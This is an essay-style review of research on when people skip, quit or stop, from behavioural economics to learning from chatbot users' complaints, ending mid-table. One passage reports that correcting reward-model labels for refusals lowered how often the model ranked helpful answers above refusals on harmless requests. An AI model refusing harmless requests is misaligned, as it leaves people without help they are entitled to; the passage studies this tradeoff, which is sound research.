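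The model of Service A is open to this criticism because its reflective user has a fixed value for every item and correctly forecasts her own behaviour. But Infante and colleagues would still accept a model that simplifies inconsistent preferences in order to calculate with them, as long as nobody claims to have found the person's true preferences. On that reading, E[S] measures what a session is worth by one reasonable standard.

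In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) offers a way to judge choices without favoring one of a person's selves over another. He agrees that "true preferences" may not exist. In his view, people weigh up the different parts of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and the weights can change with the situation. An observer should therefore defer to a person's choices unless the person misunderstood what they would lead to. In his example, Norma prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears. She picks a yellow box of pears over a red box of apples because she misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas. An observer can call her choice of box a mistake without questioning which fruit she prefers.

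After setting aside such mistakes, Bernheim calls one option better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If her remaining choices conflict, he accepts that there is no answer. For example, if she values an object at anything from $3 to $5 depending on how she is asked, the most exact estimate of her gain from owning it is $3 to $5.

Sugden, replying in 2021 to critics of his book *The Community of Advantage*, accepted that this treatment of conflicting choices needs no inner rational agent, but he objected to how it identifies mistakes. In an experiment that Bernheim helped to run, people valued the same investment differently depending on whether they saw the final payout or the interest rate. The researchers distrusted the valuation based on the interest rate if the person didn't understand compound interest. Sugden argues that the two descriptions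 are like two languages, neither more correct than the other, and that most people don't value an investment by first working out the payments and then discounting them. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) responds to the book's criticisms. According to Sugden, Bernheim defends his approach by saying that he counts only errors of fact or logic as mistakes, and never a person's judgement of what matters to her.

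Other philosophers have defended parts of the approach. Johanna Thoma argues in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) that the framework Bernheim developed with Antonio Rangel survives Sugden's criticism. Beck argues in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (2023) that economists can correct preferences without assuming an inner agent, if they take rationality to be about how a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons.

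Bernheim's position seems the most useful for skips and exits, because companies can sometimes check whether people misjudged the consequences of a choice. In Tam and Inzlicht's experiments, for example, students wrongly expected that being able to switch between videos would make them less bored. Their preference for switching rested partly on that mistaken forecast, so the preference deserves less weight, whether it came from the impulsive self or the reflective one.

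The same rule is often inconclusive. The viewer who planned on Monday to watch a film and turned it off on Friday may have understood both times how much time and attention it would take and what she would get from it. In that case the exit shows only what she preferred on Friday night. If she left because she wrongly thought the rest would be as slow as the opening, leaving was a mistake, and she might have stayed if someone had corrected her.

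## What people do when given a delay, a limit or a reason to quit

A record of someone leaving can't show whether she would stand by the decision, but experimenters can learn more by changing the conditions of the choice. They have made people wait before an app opened, let them limit their own future use, paid them to put their phones down, and used a coin toss to push them towards quitting a job or a relationship.

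### Present bias

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Economists often describe it with the quasi-hyperbolic model, in which a person multiplies the value of each event by a weight that depends on when it happens:

1 (now), βδ (next period), βδ² (the period after that), and so on

The factor δ, usually just below 1, discounts each further period by the same proportion. The factor β, also below 1, discounts everything that isn't happening now. (The earlier calculation about the slow film used β = ½ and δ = 1.)

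Suppose a woman sits down at eight in the evening to watch short videos and decides when to stop. Another hour after eleven would give her 4 units of enjoyment at the time and cost her 6 units of tiredness in the morning. Let β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95, and treat eight o'clock, eleven o'clock and the morning as successive periods. At eight, the extra hour looks like a bad idea:

0.6 × 0.95 × 4 − 0.6 × 0.95² × 6 ≈ −0.97

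At eleven, the enjoyment is immediate and the tiredness is not:

4 − 0.6 × 0.95 × 6 = +0.58

She plans to stop at eleven but keeps going when the time comes. With β = 1 she would stop as planned, because moving both events closer would change the size of the sum but not its sign.

According to the formula, a delay might help. If the app made her wait until the videos no longer counted as "now", she would weigh them as she had at eight and go to bed. But the formula doesn't specify whether "now" lasts six seconds or an hour.

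A wait is also a nuisance, and it can put off someone who has no present bias. Suppose another woman has β = 1 and a free morning, so the extra hour will cause her only 3 units of tiredness. At eleven, the hour is worth 4 − 0.95 × 3 = 1.15 to her. If the wait causes her 1.5 units of annoyance, she gives up too. The app records the same abandoned visit for both women, although the first has returned to her plan and the second has lost an hour she would have enjoyed.

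### Paying people to stop, and letting them limit themselves

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested for habit and self-control problems in how people used their own phones. In spring 2020 they recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and asked them to install an app that recorded their screen time. They studied Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The 1,933 people in the final sample had been spending an average of 153 minutes a day on these.

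The economists assigned two treatments at random and independently of each other. They offered about a quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They also gave about 60% of participants a feature for setting daily limits on each app. Changes to the limits took effect the next day.

| | Payment to use less | Self-set limits |
|---|---|---|
| Change in daily use while in force | −56 minutes (39%) | −22 minutes (16%) |
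| Change in the three weeks after payment ended | −19 minutes | – |
| Change in the three weeks after that | −12 minutes | – |
| Time that moved to other apps on the phone | None detectable | 12 minutes |
| Change in reported well-being, in standard deviations | +0.09 | +0.04 (not significant) |

Because participants were paid to cut back, the drop of 56 minutes shows that they preferred $2.50 an hour to that part of their use. They can't have valued it very highly, but someone can enjoy a video and still prefer the money.

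The weeks after the payment are more informative, because people still used the apps less even though doing so no longer earned them money. The economists attribute this to habit: using an app less now reduces the desire to use it later. Participants predicted this effect well but hardly acted on it. They could have made the paid weeks easier by cutting down in the three weeks before, but they cut only about 5 minutes a day, 12% of the reduction the economists' model predicts for people who fully account for habit.

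The limits are better evidence of reflective preferences, because people chose them ahead of time and earned nothing by doing so. About 89% of those who had the feature set a limit that would have restricted their usual use, and 78% still had one in the final weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. When a person sets a limit for tomorrow and then obeys it, she would probably endorse her exit. But she was judging her time on the app, not the video she was watching when the limit arrived, which may have been excellent.

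### How 22 minutes becomes 31% of use

The economists used a model related to the quasi-hyperbolic one. When a person plans ahead, she values x hours of use at u(x). When the time comes, she acts as if the value were

u(x) + γx

where γ is the strength of the temptation. The two treatments give a rough idea of its size. If a price of $2.50 an hour removes 56 minutes of use and removing the temptation removes 22, and if use falls in proportion to price, the temptation has the same effect as a subsidy of 2.50 × 22/56, or about $1 an hour.

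Habit makes the long-run effect larger, because giving in today increases the desire to use the apps tomorrow. In the model, past use builds up a stock of habit, s, part of which fades in each three-week period:

next s = ρ × (s + x)

Suppose each unit of this stock adds k units of use. A simplified calculation, which ignores the small drop before the payments began, can recover both numbers from the after-effects of the payment. The first three weeks give kρ × 56 = 19, so kρ ≈ 0.34. The next three give 0.34 × (56ρ + 19) = 12, so ρ ≈ 0.29. If people resisted temptation permanently, the effect on their use would eventually grow by a factor of

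1 / (1 − kρ / (1 − ρ)) ≈ 1.9

This turns 22 minutes into about 42. The full model gives 48 minutes, which is 31% of the time people spent on these apps.

The estimate assumes that the limits removed all of the temptation and had no other effect. If they removed only part of it, the true share is higher, which is why Allcott and colleagues consider the assumption conservative. But the share could also be lower. The surveys encouraged people to set limits that matched their stated ideal, and some may have kept them to please the researchers or because overriding a limit took effort. About half of the time saved went to other apps, so some participants may have wanted less Facebook but not less time on their phones.

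Individual participants also differed widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policymakers' summary of the experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A company that discounted everyone's viewing time by 31% would therefore be wrong about most of its users. The economists also stress that people can use a product more than they would like and still benefit a lot from it.

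One part of the experiment could help show whether a wait deters people by letting temptation fade or by being a nuisance. The app randomly assigned whether people who reached a limit could extend it at once, after 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all. If the wait works by letting temptation fade, and temptation fades within two minutes, the longer waits should add little. If it works by being a nuisance, 20 minutes should deter many more people than two. In June 2026 the economists were still preparing their paper on this comparison.

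### Whether people who ask for limits want them

Studies of this kind often attract people who already want to change, which makes self-control problems look more common than they are. To avoid this, Allcott and his co-authors didn't mention phones or social media in their advertisements, and they excluded the 5% of people who already used an app to limit their phone use. In the first survey, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. But every participant had agreed to install software that tracked them, and someone who feels defensive about her screen time might refuse.

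A more serious objection is that people may accept a limit without having thought about whether they need one. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) examined this in an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. The researchers offered commitment contracts, which penalise people for missing a target and give them no financial gain for meeting it. The only obvious reason to sign one is to force oneself to do something. But about half of the people who accepted a contract to go to the gym more often also accepted one to go less often.

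It is hard to see how the same person could need both a contract for more visits and one for fewer. The number of people who accept both probably understates the problem. If some people accept or reject each offer at random, with even odds, then for every one who accepts both contracts, another accepts only the contract for more visits and appears to have a genuine wish to exercise. Carrera and colleagues also found little connection between accepting a contract and measures of how inconsistent people's choices were over time. When they made people more aware of such inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell, although people who understand their own weakness should want more help with it.

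Allcott and his co-authors reply that their participants kept setting limits over 12 weeks, whereas the gym study measured a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. They also found that people who used the limits more tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down, which wouldn't happen if they had chosen at random. Their other measure, based on how much people valued a payment for using their phones less, suggested even greater awareness of self-control problems. These are good answers, and they suggest that one tap on "remind me to take a break" is weak evidence of a reflective preference, while a limit someone has kept for two months is much stronger evidence.

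### A wait before the app opens

An app called one sec makes people wait before they can open certain other apps, which they choose themselves. When they try to open one, an animation plays, for six seconds by default, and then they can continue or go back.

In a six-week field experiment with 280 people, users turned back in 36% of their attempts to open an app. They also made 37% fewer attempts in the sixth week than in the first. Together, the two changes cut actual openings by 57%. Participants reported afterwards that they spent less time on these apps and were more satisfied with their use.

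The short delay prevented many app openings, as we would expect if people open apps partly on impulse. But these people had chosen to install a tool for using their phones less, so the 36% can't be a general rate of impulsive opening. The fall in attempts is also relative to the users' own first week. People tend to install such a tool when their phone use has got out of hand, and some would have cut down anyway.

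A second experiment, with 500 people online, tested the parts of the tool separately using social media videos. The option to go back reduced viewing the most. The wait also reduced it, but a message asking people to think about what they were doing had no effect. People who open an app by habit can always close it, but they have to think of doing so. The button puts that option in front of them as they decide whether to continue. Some people may also have pressed it because they thought they were supposed to.

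*A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,039 existing users of one sec for an average of 13.4 weeks. Over time, people tried to open the apps less often but went ahead with a larger share of their attempts. The researchers conclude that people were opening apps more intentionally. That may be right, but users could also have got used to the animation and learned to tap through it.

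In an invented example, a user tries to open an app 100 times a week, 60 times automatically and 40 deliberately. She turns back at the animation in 60% of the automatic attempts, so she abandons 36 attempts and opens the app 64 times. Later she makes only 23 automatic attempts and the same 40 deliberate ones. She still turns back in 60% of the automatic ones, so she now abandons about 14 attempts out of 63, and the share she carries through has risen from 64% to 78%. A second user might also fall from 100 attempts to 63 but keep the same mix of automatic and deliberate ones, and abandon only 14 because she no longer notices the animation. Their records would be identical, but the company could tell the two users apart by changing the animation. If the second user then turns back more often, she had stopped noticing the old one.

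People in the study also took breaks from the tool. Their use appeared to rise during a break and fall quickly once the break ended. This suggests that the tool was still helping to keep their use down, and that their preferences hadn't changed permanently.

### Reflection without effort

If delays work by giving people time to reflect, asking them to reflect should work as well. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* reports a trial that made this comparison with 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17. After recording their phone use for two weeks, the researchers assigned them at random to one of three interruptions whenever they opened a social media app. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* gives these changes in total daily use compared with the first two weeks:

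| What happened when they opened an app | Change in daily use |
|---|---|
| A prompt to reflect | No significant change |
| A request to plan their use | −33.8% |
| A short wait | −38.0% |

The teenagers were randomly assigned to either a wait or a prompt to reflect, so the large difference between these groups is good evidence that the wait itself mattered. Comparing the teenagers' phone use with their own earlier use can mislead, because school holidays or the novelty of the study might have changed it, but those influences would have affected both groups.

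This fits the failure of the message in the one sec experiment and counts against the idea that a pause works mainly by making people think. The planning result is harder to interpret, because having to state a plan makes a teenager consider how long she wants to stay but also gives her a small task to do before she can get in.

The teenagers also had fewer but longer sessions. The researchers see this as a move from automatic checking to deliberate use. But the marginal value theorem predicts the same pattern even if users don't reflect, because a wait before each session is like a longer trip between food patches.

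Self-reported well-being, satisfaction and social connection didn't fall in any of the groups. That is some evidence that the teenagers lost little they cared about, although 269 people is a small sample for detecting a modest loss.

### What a small obstacle can show

Even if people turn back only because waiting is tedious, their quitting still shows that the visits they abandon aren't worth much to them. A person who gives up because of a six-second wait must, at that moment, value the visit only slightly more than the next best thing she could do.

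The argument depends on her giving the wait its proper weight, however, and a present-biased person gives it too much. Put the same delay in front of a language course. Suppose a lesson takes 2 units of effort now and repays 4 in the next period. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95 as before, she does the lesson:

−2 + 0.6 × 0.95 × 4 = +0.28

If the wait costs another 0.5 units, the total falls to −0.22 and she gives up. Yet if she had decided one period ahead, she would have wanted to do the lesson even with the wait:

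0.6 × 0.95 × (−2.5) + 0.6 × 0.95² × 4 ≈ +0.74

A delay therefore leads people to give up whatever has little net appeal at the moment of choice. A delay before a feed may mostly prevent visits people would rather not make, but one before a course could prevent lessons they wanted to take. A company that treated every visit abandoned after a delay as unwanted would misread those missed lessons.

Autoplay raises the same problem in reverse, because it removes a small obstacle. If a viewer watches less with autoplay off, her total viewing time can't show whether the break let her notice that it was late or the next episode wasn't worth the effort of reaching for the remote.

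Allcott and colleagues offer a more useful test. They call a feature addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. A streaming service could ask viewers on Monday whether they want autoplay on Friday night and apply their answers. If viewers kept turning it off for months, that would be much better evidence that they don't want autoplay than a drop in viewing after the company changed the default for everyone.

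### Quitting a job on the toss of a coin

Delays and limits tend to make people leave sooner, or not start, and the people who choose them are often glad of the result. For larger decisions, it is harder to find out whether people leave at the right time, because researchers can't order anyone to resign or divorce. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, got round this with a website where people struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit their job, tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change and tails meant leaving things as they were. He surveyed participants two and six months later.

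The site collected 22,511 usable coin tosses in about a year, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. Many people followed the result. Heads raised the share who had made the change within two months by 11 percentage points for important decisions and by 36 for smaller ones, such as going on a diet or getting a tattoo.

At six months, people who had made an important change were about one point happier on a ten-point scale than those who hadn't. That comparison proves little, because people who leave a job may differ in many ways from those who stay. The coin allows a better one. Chance alone decided who got heads, so any later difference between the heads and tails groups should come from the toss. The formula is

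effect of the change = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

For important decisions at six months, Levitt's estimates imply a numerator of about 0.24 points. Dividing this by the denominator, 0.112, gives an estimated effect of changing of about 2.15 points. This estimate applies only to people so undecided that a coin could sway them. If such people judged their options well, the effect should be about zero, since they would be equally well off either way. The large positive effect suggests that they had been too reluctant to change. At two months, the estimate was only 0.55 and not statistically significant.

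The result is fragile because dividing by 0.112 multiplies everything in the numerator by about nine, including any error. If getting heads cheered people up by a tenth of a point for some other reason, such as relief at having permission to leave, the estimate would rise by almost 0.9 points. The estimates for single questions are even less certain. The estimated gain from quitting a job was 5.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7 to 9.7. People with important decisions already averaged 6.9 at six months, so a typical gain of 5 points is hard to believe.

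The participants were also unusual, since Levitt recruited most of them through media connected with his *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and many were young, male and highly educated. Only 8,159 of the tosses led to a completed six-month survey. To check for bias, he used surveys of friends or relatives whom some participants had named beforehand. An earlier version, *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), reports that, for important decisions, about 86% of people who had obeyed the coin answered the two-month survey, compared with 80% of those who hadn't, so the responses exaggerate how often people obeyed. But happy people who got heads were not noticeably more likely to answer than happy people who got tails, a difference that would have been more damaging.

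Levitt's evidence supports the claim that people who have agonised over leaving a job or a partner may have waited too long, but not that quitting is generally good. The important decisions in the study also included starting a business, having a child and going back to school, but the gains at six months were statistically significant only for leaving a job and ending a relationship. The estimate for quitting smoking was negative, though far too imprecise to mean much. In the earlier version of the paper, Levitt went further, concluding that the saying "winners never quit and quitters never win" may be very poor advice.

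### Too fast with small things, too slow with large ones

It is tempting to conclude that people skip small things too fast and leave large ones too late. Present bias could produce both errors. A present-biased listener may skip a song with a dull opening too soon, as with the slow film. Leaving a job has the opposite effect on timing, because the awkward conversation and the lost pay come first. Suppose they cost 5 units now and a better job is worth 7 in the next period. With the same β and δ as before, resigning today is worth

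−5 + 0.6 × 0.95 × 7 ≈ −1.0

but resigning next month looks worthwhile:

0.6 × 0.95 × (−5) + 0.6 × 0.95² × 7 ≈ +0.9

When next month comes, the first calculation applies again, so she can spend years planning to resign next month. Levitt's participants showed some of this delay. At two months they had made fewer changes than they had predicted, but by six months the shortfall had disappeared.

There is better evidence that people leave large things too late than that they leave small things too early. Levitt's study gives moderate support for the first claim, at least among people already close to leaving. In the boredom experiments, being able to switch sometimes left students more bored, but this doesn't show that they should have watched any particular video for longer. In the foraging games, where the stakes were also small, people more often stayed too long. In Levitt's data, making one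 of the less important changes had almost no effect on happiness at six months (−0.08 points, with an interval of about −0.5 to 0.3), though these changes included getting a tattoo, which is a much bigger decision than skipping a song.

Levitt's coin-toss method could show whether listeners skip songs too soon. A recommender already predicts how likely a listener is to skip each song, so a music service could find songs with about an even chance of being skipped. With the listener's consent, it could then toss a coin and, after heads, ask her to finish the song if she tries to skip it. The next day it would ask everyone in both groups how much they had enjoyed the session and whether they wanted to hear the song again. If people who got heads were happier with the session, listeners had been skipping too soon. If they were less happy, the skips had been good judgements, at least for songs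 with about an even chance of being skipped.

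## Learning from dissatisfaction in chatbot conversations

A person has to stay in the conversation to complain to a chatbot. Suppose the woman with the wine stain asks how to get red wine out of a rug, and the chatbot recommends diluted bleach. She writes back, "It's wool. Won't that ruin it?" The chatbot apologises and tells her to blot the stain with cold water and a little mild detergent. She asks how to dry the rug, reads the reply and leaves.

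She sent her second message because the first answer was bad and her third because the second answer was good, but a company that rewarded continued conversation would give both answers the same credit. If the chatbot had recommended cold water at the start, she would have sent two messages instead of three, and the company would have scored that better conversation lower. Her silence at the end is as hard to interpret as any other, but we can tell from her messages which answer failed and why.

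### From a complaint to training data

Companies rarely share their logs, so most researchers use public ones. WildChat contains over a million conversations with OpenAI's models, from people who got free access in return for sharing what they wrote. Researchers use a language model to search each conversation for messages in which the user reacts to the previous answer.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts negative reactions into four kinds. The woman could have rephrased her question ("How do I get wine out of a wool rug?"), said that the answer was wrong ("That's terrible advice"), said so and corrected it ("Not bleach, it's wool"), or asked for something the answer had left out ("Is that safe on wool?"). Her actual message is partly a correction and partly a question. Liu and colleagues would label it a correction because they keep the most informative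 label when two apply.

The amount of dissatisfaction found in chat logs depends heavily on who reads them. Liu and colleagues read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback, most of it negative, in well over half of the messages after the first. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, which labelled 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 on the same source and found dissatisfaction in only 4.4% of utterances.

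Some of this gap comes from different definitions and samples, but the software also misses much of the feedback. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with their own reading of whole conversations. It found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Shi and colleagues report that GPT-4 and human experts agreed on dissatisfaction with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human experts agreed with each other about as well.

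Once the software has found a complaint, engineers can turn it into a pair of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They often train on such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)])

Here π(A) is the probability the model being trained assigns to answer A, π₀(A) is the probability it assigned before training, and β sets how strongly changes from π₀ affect the loss. At the start, π(A) equals π₀(A) for every answer, so the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the cold-water answer and halving that of the bleach answer lowers the loss to 0.63.

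The formula doesn't include the reason she complained. If the cold-water answer is also longer and better laid out than the bleach answer, training will reinforce length and layout along with the advice.

### Where the better answer comes from

A chat log contains the answer the user rejected but seldom a good one to compare it with. Only 491 of 88,920 conversations went from clear dissatisfaction to clear satisfaction. Shi and colleagues therefore ask GPT-4 to write the missing answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, have the model being trained write it. Peng and colleagues train a reward model on scores instead, so they don't need a good answer for comparison.

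| | WildFeedback | DRIFT | WildReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Complaints, corrections and praise | Complaints and corrections | Complaints, corrections, praise and relevant further questions |
| Preferred answer | From GPT-4 or the model in training | From the model in training | None; each answer gets a score from 1 to 4 |
| Training | Imitation of the preferred answers, then DPO | Two rounds of DPO | A reward model, which then chooses pairs for DPO |
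| Example of the gain | Phi 3 on Arena-Hard: 15.4% to 32.4% | Qwen2.5-7B on WildBench: 48.7 to 51.7 | Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard: 55.7% to 63.5% |

All three projects trained small open models, and language models judged the answers in each of these benchmarks. The gains aren't comparable because the models and tests differ.

The gain for WildFeedback looks the largest, but most of it may have little to do with users. In that version, GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted, for example a method that is safe on wool, and then wrote an answer to match. Shi and colleagues also trained Phi 3 on pairs of answers to a standard set of prompts. GPT-4 had written both answers and picked the better one. This training raised Phi 3's score to 30.5%, so learning from GPT-4 could account for about 15 of the 17 points. There is better evidence that the complaints themselves help in the version where the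 model in training wrote both answers, one with the summary and one without. Qwen 2 reached 36.1% in that version, against 29.2% with the standard prompts. In a few other comparisons, the standard prompts did as well or better.

Wang and colleagues have the model they are training write the preferred answers, instead of using a stronger model. They show it the whole conversation, including the user's complaint, and tell it to do better. The answer the user complained about is the rejected one. When the model wrote the rejected answers too, its WildBench score fell to 46.2, so real failures seem to be more useful than made-up ones. Another method used answers that users had liked as the preferred ones and lowered the score to 37.9, possibly because those answers came from older versions of ChatGPT.

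Some of DRIFT's success comes from longer answers. On AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark, the same model's win rate rose by nine points, but by only three after a correction for length.

Peng and colleagues sort reactions into five levels: rejection, correction, neutral, engagement and explicit satisfaction. They drop the neutral ones and number the others from 1 to 4, which leaves about 186,000 scored answers. Their reward model learns the probability that the user's reaction will exceed each level, and the reward is the expected level:

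R = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

The bleach answer gets a reward of 1.95 if these probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.05, and the cold-water answer gets 2.8 if they are 0.95, 0.7 and 0.15. Unlike a fixed set of pairs, the reward model can score answers that no user has seen. Training Llama 3.1 8B with it raised the model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for a conventional reward model.

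Users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such cases and correct 572 labels, about three in every thousand. The corrections raised the share of tests in which the reward model ranked a proper refusal above a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. But on harmless requests, they lowered the share in which it ranked the helpful answer above a refusal from 97% to 72%.

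Counting further questions as approval is riskier. "How do I dry it?" is a fair sign that the woman accepted the advice about cold water, but an answer that left out a necessary step would prompt a question too. Like *WILDREWARD*, *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating follow-ups as positive. It would treat attempts to fix an answer as negative and train the model to provoke fewer of them. The number of attempts also falls when people give up, so a company that used this measure would have to check that users weren't leaving.

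### Whether complaints are too noisy to learn from

All of this assumes that a complaint helps a model write a better answer. To test that, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini replace answers that users had complained about. It wrote one version from the original question alone and another after also seeing the old answer and the complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate 20,000 of the new answers. These are the results for conversations from WildChat:

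| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Answers written from the question alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Seeing the complaint helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, but hurt on WildBench, which has longer and harder tasks from real users. With conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log in which many people were testing chatbots, it also hurt on WildBench, and it helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench.

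Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the person wants, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes makes it follow instructions less closely. The rug example shows how that could happen. The woman's first message didn't mention wool, so a model that learns to answer it with advice for wool is learning to assume a material that many other people's rugs aren't made of.

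They also found that praise is a poor guide. Messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users congratulate a chatbot for answering a request it should have refused.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback works and the evaluation is at fault. They took 1,000 real complaints and asked two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, to revise the answers with and without seeing the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether each revision resolved the complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of successful revisions from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B.

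They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better, this time without showing it the complaint. When only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem, Gemini preferred that revision in only 34% of 215 cases for the large model and 54% of 274 cases for the small one.

Their controlled test is the strongest evidence of a fault in the evaluation. The researchers took good answers to hard questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and had a model insert an error into each. In one example, a database command loses a condition and deletes every user instead of only the inactive ones. When the judge compared an original with its damaged copy, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. The large model then revised the damaged answers, both with and without the complaint. When only the revision made with the complaint corrected the error, the judge chose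 it just 55% of the time. Revisions made without the complaint changed style more often, and the added polish seems to have hidden the mistake.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker, because the check itself is less reliable there. Its agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.81 in the controlled test but only 0.24 on real complaints, in a sample of 63. Some of the 215 cases may therefore not be decisive at all. The judge chose the complaint-informed revision in about 73 of them. If it is really right 80% of the time, at most 91 of the 215 cases, or 42%, can be truly decisive. With a kappa of 0.24, that is hard to rule out. (Kappa can understate agreement when most cases have the same label. If the annotators and the software both called 89% of revisions fixed, 0.24 would still mean that they agreed 85% of the time.)

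The check also favours the model that saw the complaint, because it tests whether the revision does what the user wanted, and only that model had been told what she wanted. The rise from 70% to 89% is good evidence that models can act on complaints, but weaker evidence that the complaints were justified.

The reply also doesn't fully explain the losses on WildBench. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge on both benchmarks, with the same instructions, and it gave the complaint-trained models higher scores on MT-Bench. A general bias against such answers should have lowered scores on both. Don-Yehiya and colleagues could answer that judges do worst on problems they can't solve themselves, which would lower scores more on WildBench, the harder benchmark, and they have some evidence for that. But they revised existing answers rather than training models. DRIFT trained models on complaints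 and improved their WildBench scores, so the training method probably matters too.

The way they filtered complaints may explain more of the disagreement than the judge does. Before the test on real complaints, they had a model discard any that applied to only one user, such as a request for a vegan version from someone who had asked for a pasta recipe. Only 47.9% of the complaints remained. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without such a filter. Learning from a complaint that accurately describes what one person needed can still make the answer worse for the next person who asks. The woman's message contains both kinds of lesson, since everyone should be told that bleach damages wool, but her rug being wool is no reason to assume that other people's are.

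The small model's 53% also raises a doubt about DRIFT, which treats every new answer as better than the old one. If DRIFT's models fix complaints at a similar rate, nearly half of its preferred answers may repeat the fault.

### Mouse movements and gaze

Most people never complain, so some researchers look for signs of dissatisfaction in how people read. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers while they asked chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. An ordinary webcam tracked their eyes. In 695 of the tasks, the workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred.

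Models that saw only the text predicted these choices correctly about 55% of the time. A model that also used the mouse and gaze data reached 64%, but the researchers had picked its 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the test cases, which tends to inflate accuracy. Without that step, accuracy was 61%, which is the safer figure.

People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. Mouse movements were more informative than eye movements, mainly because people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long answer. Training eight small language models on preferences predicted from text alone improved their answers by 0.12 points on a ten-point scale. Adding mouse data raised the gain to 0.35, but adding gaze as well reduced it to 0.19.

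These workers compared two answers and had agreed to spend at least 90 seconds on each task. People at home usually see one answer, and they may linger on it because it worries them. The woman might read the line about bleach three times with the pointer resting on it. Williams and colleagues' search study also found that time on the page did not indicate satisfaction. Companies can easily track the pointer without the user's knowledge, and Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage tracking without consent.

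### Interrupting a coding agent

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, and a user can stop it before it finishes. Anthropic measured how often users interrupt Claude Code, its coding agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users interrupted about 5% of steps and experienced users about 9%.

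Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, but they also trusted it with more, so interruptions don't simply measure dissatisfaction. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action beforehand and so have less need to interrupt.

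Suppose that 10 of every 100 steps go wrong (the figures here are invented). A new user refuses five of them when the agent asks for permission and interrupts the other five. An experienced user has turned off the requests, so she interrupts nine and misses one. Both had the same amount of trouble, but the log shows nearly twice as many interruptions for the experienced user. An engineer would also need to count refusals and compare people who use the same settings. The settings have since changed too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that in August 2026 the company made a mode with fewer requests the default on most plans, after finding that users approved 97% of permission requests.

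Correcting an agent also takes knowledge. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. 虎嗅网's *40万次Claude Code真实对话分析* (2026), a Chinese summary of the results, reports that 19% of novices gave up after running into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% of experts. People were classed as experts by how well they directed the task, whatever their job title. If equal numbers of novices and experts run into trouble, about three-quarters of those who give up will be novices. A company that learns only from corrections will therefore learn more about the problems that experts notice.

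Likewise, the woman complained about the advice to use bleach on the rug because she knew that bleach can damage wool. Someone who didn't know this would have thanked the chatbot and followed the advice.

### What the words add

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a controlled test of how much the content of a complaint matters. They gave the models complaints of three strengths and counted how often each model then corrected the error.

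| What the complaint contained | Large model | Small model |
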